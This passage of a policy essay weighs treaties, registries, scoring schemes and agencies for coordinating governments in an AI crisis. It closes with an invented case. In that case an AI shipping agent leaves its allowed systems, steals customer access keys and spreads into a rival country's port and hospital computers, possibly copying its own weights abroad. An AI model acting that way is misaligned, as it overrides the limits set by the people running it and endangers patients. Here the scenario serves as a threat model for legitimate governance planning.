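Even where treaties failed to make governments cooperate, their organisations did useful work. Their clearest advantage is a permanent staff. The IAEA has specialists on call at all hours, and after Fukushima it could transfer experts from its other departments. WHO staff look for outbreaks every day, which is how they found the Wuhan notice. The FSB has only a small secretariat, and the G7 has none. Maintaining a permanent staff depends more on money and a building than on a treaty, as the test-ban organisation shows, but governments are more likely to fund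 an organisation for decades if a treaty obliges them to.

Treaty bodies also collect data between emergencies, because nobody can recognise an unusual level of radiation without knowing the normal level. Researchers could trace the ruthenium cloud because stations across Europe had been collecting air samples for years, and Hopp and colleagues needed filters from before the release. AI has no equivalent yet. If one company's agents began probing hospital networks in twenty countries, no international body would have a record of how much probing is normal.

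The duty gives officials something to cite. After Nyonoksa, the convention gave the IAEA a routine reason to ask Russia about the accident without accusing it of anything. Russia's answer was unhelpful, but it is on the record, and lawyers can show that part of it was wrong. Governments also had an agreed standard for judging China's conduct in January 2020. When governments failed to coordinate over the Grok images, no one had broken a rule, so it was harder to say who should have done what.

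Small states also fare better in treaty bodies than in informal ones. Experts from 62 states helped to write the Early Notification Convention, and the expert from Côte d'Ivoire spoke for the African group and the wider group of developing countries. A state without nuclear facilities can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system if its neighbour has an active nuclear programme and hasn't joined the convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations. Thailand still has no seat on the FSB or the Basel Committee, but it has the same vote in the World Health Assembly as China.

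## What can be agreed before a crisis

Governments finished the nuclear notification convention in five months partly because they already had non-binding guidelines on the subject. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed several ways to give governments a similar head start on AI. These range from arrangements that need only a few willing agencies and companies to a treaty that both the United States and China would have to ratify.

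### Treaty texts written in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements on AI now and sign them after a disaster, when resistance is likely to be weaker. The drafts would include "red lines", risks that every signatory treats as unacceptable, and crossing one would trigger a prepared procedure. For example, if someone used a model to help design a biological weapon, governments would have to report the threat to one another.

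A draft agreement will save time in a crisis only if states have already settled its scope, main duties and technical terms. It also needs separable parts, so that after an attack on hospitals, for example, negotiators can adopt the rules that fit and leave the rest. It should rely on existing authorities for enforcement, because new ones take years to build.

The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate, to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American officials had written a full draft years before other countries were willing to agree, and delegates tried out positions in informal talks alongside the official ones.

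Kigali is a weaker precedent than it looks. Governments had been discussing proposals since 2009, and no sudden disaster prompted the agreement. It also amended a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, with yearly meetings and a fund to help poorer countries pay for compliance. Even so, the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022. AI has no parent treaty to amend, so governments would have to recruit every member for a draft treaty during the emergency.

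Timing may be a bigger problem. Before a crisis, no government knows whether its companies will cause the harm or its hospitals will suffer it, so each has some reason to accept fair rules. Afterwards, the country at fault and the victim will want different terms. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from COVID-19 that crises with disputed origins, politicised experts and somebody to blame are the least likely to produce agreement. A crisis in which an AI agent escaped from one country into a rival's networks could easily have all three features. This is a good reason to sign the easier parts, such as the rules on warnings, beforehand.

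Some of Chatham House's other recommendations need little or no agreement between states. Each government could give itself emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, such as the power to demand a company's data or temporarily restrict a model, with courts checking how officials use them. Allied AI safety institutes could also form joint rapid-response teams.

### Response plans on file

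Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose a set of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file an "if-then" plan for each, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for example, that a cloud company will cut off a customer only under a court order, and that no agency plans to ask for one. The scenarios could be public while the plans stay confidential.

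The registry is useful because it helps participants learn about each other. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players do not know exactly where the danger point lies, contributions collapse because each player expects the others to contribute less, even though the players would prefer to cooperate. In the disclosure game described earlier, a government had to be two-thirds confident that the other side would disclose. A dated plan filed before a crisis could supply some of that confidence.

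But a company could file a plan that it has no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this and suggests that companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Good plans could also help a company win government contracts. A company with the payoffs in the earlier example would gain 7 points by withholding information in a crisis and lose about 4.7 later, so a bond worth 2.4 points would be enough to change its decision. Someone would still have to know that the trigger had occurred, and that usually depends on the company's own logs. Governments are unlikely to post bonds.

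Mengesha does not expect rival powers to share a registry soon, and would start with one inside a single country or between two friendly ones, such as the United States and Britain. Other countries could join later if the formats were compatible.

A registry records what others intend, but a government also has to know whether it could do its own part. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, and the country then faced a virus that people could spread without symptoms. To avoid relying on one forecast, Mengesha and colleagues rate each government capability against many scenarios. These cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and vary in features such as whether anyone intended the harm. A rater asks whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could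 replace it, then scores its effectiveness and side effects.

In the pilot, coordination helped in most scenarios but rarely ended a crisis. When the team counted only capabilities that could stop the chain of events without serious side effects, containing a deployed model ranked first, at 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, a well-run international meeting would plausibly achieve little if nobody there could contain the model.

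Prepared plans could also cover models that companies use internally before release. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs of lost control. It would pass each report to a working group with a ready-made playbook, for instance for isolating a network or revoking access. Companies would also report a score for how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

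effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

A model's score is the computation used to train it (C) multiplied by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R). Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10²⁶. If the same model were sealed in a laboratory, with a reach of 0.01, its score would be one-fiftieth of that. A higher score would bring stricter controls, much as riskier loans require a bank to hold more capital. Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models because a company can connect a sealed model to other systems overnight.

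Companies would supply many of the inputs and benefit from low scores, as banks did with their internal models before the Basel Committee set a floor. Mehta also concedes that no US agency has authority to require these reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

### A stability board for AI

In 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. It would work with national regulators to limit disruption AI causes between states and, in Eurasia Group's summary, "to react when disruptions occur".

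The most detailed design is in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. The paper proposes a body under the G20 that would write non-binding standards and review how members apply them. SCSP rejects a treaty because ratification is difficult and many people distrust international institutions. It wants China to join, partly to discourage it from setting up a rival forum. Countries outside the G20 could join if they host an AI company above a certain computing threshold, and the companies themselves would vote.

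States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum for states that host none. Suppose there are 20 states and ten companies, six of them American, three Chinese and one French. The American government and companies would together have about 35 per cent of the votes, the Chinese about 17 per cent, and a state without a company about 2.5 per cent. China and India would have reason to object. Companies would also be voting on the standards for their own products.

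Members of an AI board would also lack the domestic powers that FSB members have, so they could agree that a model should come off the market but be unable to remove it. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility that any international body would be too slow if it reacted after a dangerous system was loose. The board would be better suited to work it could do before a crisis, such as collecting response plans, keeping contact lists current and running exercises.

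### Treaty limits and an agency to check them

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a new treaty. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits. AI safety institutes would examine each model during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the company's security and management, cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres.

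The limit would be hard to set. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so members would have to keep revising the limit. The audits would depend on tests that cannot certify a model as safe, as the British institute has said. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat computation only as a first filter. They also accept that governments may not sign until people have seen concrete harm.

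Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, according to Just Security. In 2023, he and colleagues had proposed a similar authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

The IAEA took less than four years to found. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. Just Security puts this at a decade when it argues that the world cannot wait that long. The agency's inspection powers took much longer to develop. According to *International AI Institutions*, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after the treaty of 1968, and gained its strongest inspection powers in 1997. A willing group of governments could probably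 found an AI agency within a few years, but the agency might not be able to check much for a long time.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an international AI agency in steps (the NPT is the 1968 nuclear treaty). Safety institutes would first test models together, then agree on common safeguards, then monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects the project to take years or decades.

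A threat to withhold chips works only on countries that need to import them, and it would come mostly from the United States. China is already subject to American chip controls and is developing its own chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by an expert group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and objects that export controls are making cooperation harder. The expert group therefore opposes the main incentive Belfield proposes for joining.

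### Whether the major powers would sign

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks nearly all such work before a crisis is wasted. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he sees no incentive for the United States or China to accept outside checks on their models, and he thinks middle powers have no leverage over either. Even a good compromise would be out of date before negotiations ended, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law on a minor subject and almost failed once politicians decided the subject was important.

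Leicht expects leaders to make narrow deals in late-night summits after something has gone wrong, with experts playing little part. He cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a naval arms race only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He warns that the Treaty of Versailles came out of a similar setting, with angry politicians overruling their advisers. To prepare, he recommends that officials have short, modular proposals ready, so he and Chatham House largely agree on what to do now.

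Since then, the United States has proposed an AI incident channel to China, and the two presidents have agreed on one. Leicht's argument therefore still looks right for inspections but too strong for warnings, which require little of the sender and which each side wants from the other.

He partly accepts the usual reply, that incentives change after a disaster. They do, but not always in favour of agreement. Governments agreed a treaty within months of Chernobyl. COVID-19 was far worse, and almost seven years later they still cannot sign the treaty that followed it. When the US government became alarmed by Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cut off every foreign user, including its allies.

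The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, Leicht's best example of a successful reactive treaty, was not a treaty. The State Department told Congress that it consisted of political commitments without legal force. Inspectors from the IAEA, a treaty body, reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, without needing anyone's consent, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The deal suggests that a non-binding agreement can include strict inspection if a treaty body supplies the inspectors, but that it can also end very quickly.

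### What each task needs

| Task | What it depends on | Is informal agreement enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and technical exchange | Companies that must report, and an office that answers | Mostly |
| Shutting down one model | A government with power over the company or its computers | Yes, if that government agrees |
| A long joint pause in training | Proof that rivals have also stopped | Not between rivals |
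| Inspection | A right to enter, and trained staff | Only by invitation |
| Compensation | Money, and a rule on who owes it | For the first payments, not the final bill |

A short, non-binding list of what to report and to whom is usually enough for governments to warn each other, if domestic law makes companies supply the facts. It is not enough when a government would rather stay silent.

Shutting down a single model that runs in one company's data centres is also possible without a treaty. Other governments can ask for the shutdown and see for themselves whether the service has stopped. The hard part is making sure the home government has the power to order it.

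A long pause is different because each company or country gains by training in secret while the others wait. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, divide compute governance into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They suggest chips with built-in limits or chips that need a fresh licence to keep working, a global register of chips, and identity checks on buyers. They admit that several of the hardware measures are not ready. A pause in the next year or two would have to rely on satellite images, electricity use and site visits. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers. An informal pause between friendly governments might last for weeks, but one between rivals probably would not last long without inspection.

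A government can invite inspectors without a treaty, as Iran in effect did. A treaty can add challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to another's site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these, but no member has ever requested one, probably because a demand is a serious accusation and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Compensation has a useful precedent in space law. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object, or allows a launch from its territory, must pay for the damage if it falls on another country, regardless of fault. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the clean-up, claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million in 1981. The treaty thus helped Canada recover part of its costs from a Cold War opponent. It also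 made states liable for private launches from their territory, and a country damaged by a foreign company's AI would want a similar rule. The United States and China would have the least reason to accept one, because they would be liable for the most companies.

### An invented case, hour by hour

In this invented case, a company in country A runs an AI agent that manages shipping orders. On a Friday evening the agent, trying to clear a backlog, leaves the systems it is meant to use and spreads to computers at a port and two hospitals in a rival country, B. The agent's software runs on those computers, but the model directing it stays in A. The agent reaches the model with access keys it stole from the company's customers.

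Each side needs information that the other has. The company can't tell the agent's requests from genuine ones without a list of the infected computers, which only B can provide. Only the company's logs show how the agent breaks in. The company could switch the model off for everyone, but hospitals in other countries use it. The agent controls 100 computers after the first hour, and the number doubles every 12 hours.

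| | Ad hoc call | Standing informal body with filed plans | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | An engineer blocks one account. Nobody in A knows whom to call in B. | The engineer follows the filed plan and calls A's duty officer, who sends B a standard alert. | The company alerts A's contact point, where lawyers ask whether the harm is serious enough for the duty to apply. |
| Day 1 | B assumes that A ordered an attack and does not take its call. | Engineers exchange the infected addresses and the logs, and the company blocks the agent. | A notifies B. The exchange of data starts that night and works by hour 36. |
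| Day 3 | The leaders speak, and the company switches the model off for everyone. | B wants the model off until it has studied all the logs. The filed plan promised 48 hours. | B asks for an inspection. A offers the logs but not access to the model. |
| Week 2 | B bans the company's products and still suspects an attack. | B accepts that the agent escaped, but A refuses to pay the hospitals. | Inspectors report that they found no human order, and B files a claim for damages. |
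| Where it stalls | Finding the right person, and being believed | The longer shutdown, outside proof and the bill | The legal threshold, then access |

The timings are assumptions, but real cases suggest they are plausible. American diplomats waited about 12 hours for a meeting in Beijing after the 2001 air collision, and OpenAI's report on the Medicare portal took nine days to reach the top of the Australian government. The agent has reached about 400 computers if the two sides stop it at hour 24, about 750 at hour 36, and about 6,000 at hour 72. The treaty body's extra half-day therefore matters much less than the ad hoc call's two-day delay.

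The informal body is fastest here because the company filed an honest plan and A and B are both members, but neither can safely be assumed. If the plan was only for show, the engineer would have nobody to call, and the first day would go much as it does in the ad hoc case. If A were the United States and B were China, they would have no registry of plans, only the alert channel that the two governments are still developing.

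The treaty body would respond faster if its members had agreed beforehand on a list of events that always require a warning, such as any loss of control over an agent. A's lawyers would then not have to decide in the first hour whether to issue one. The dispute over access on day 3 would remain, because A has good reasons to keep B's inspectors away from its most valuable model. A might accept a neutral team that could read the logs but not copy the weights.

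The result would be different if the agent had copied the model's weights and was running on rented computers in ten countries. The company's switch would no longer work, and A and B would need help from cloud companies and officials in all ten. A standing body that included those countries would then be far more useful than a line between A and B. The result would also be different if A's intelligence service had released the agent deliberately, because A would then send no honest alert under any of these arrangements. Under the treaty, B could still demand an answer and an inspection, and a refusal would give other governments some reason to believe B.
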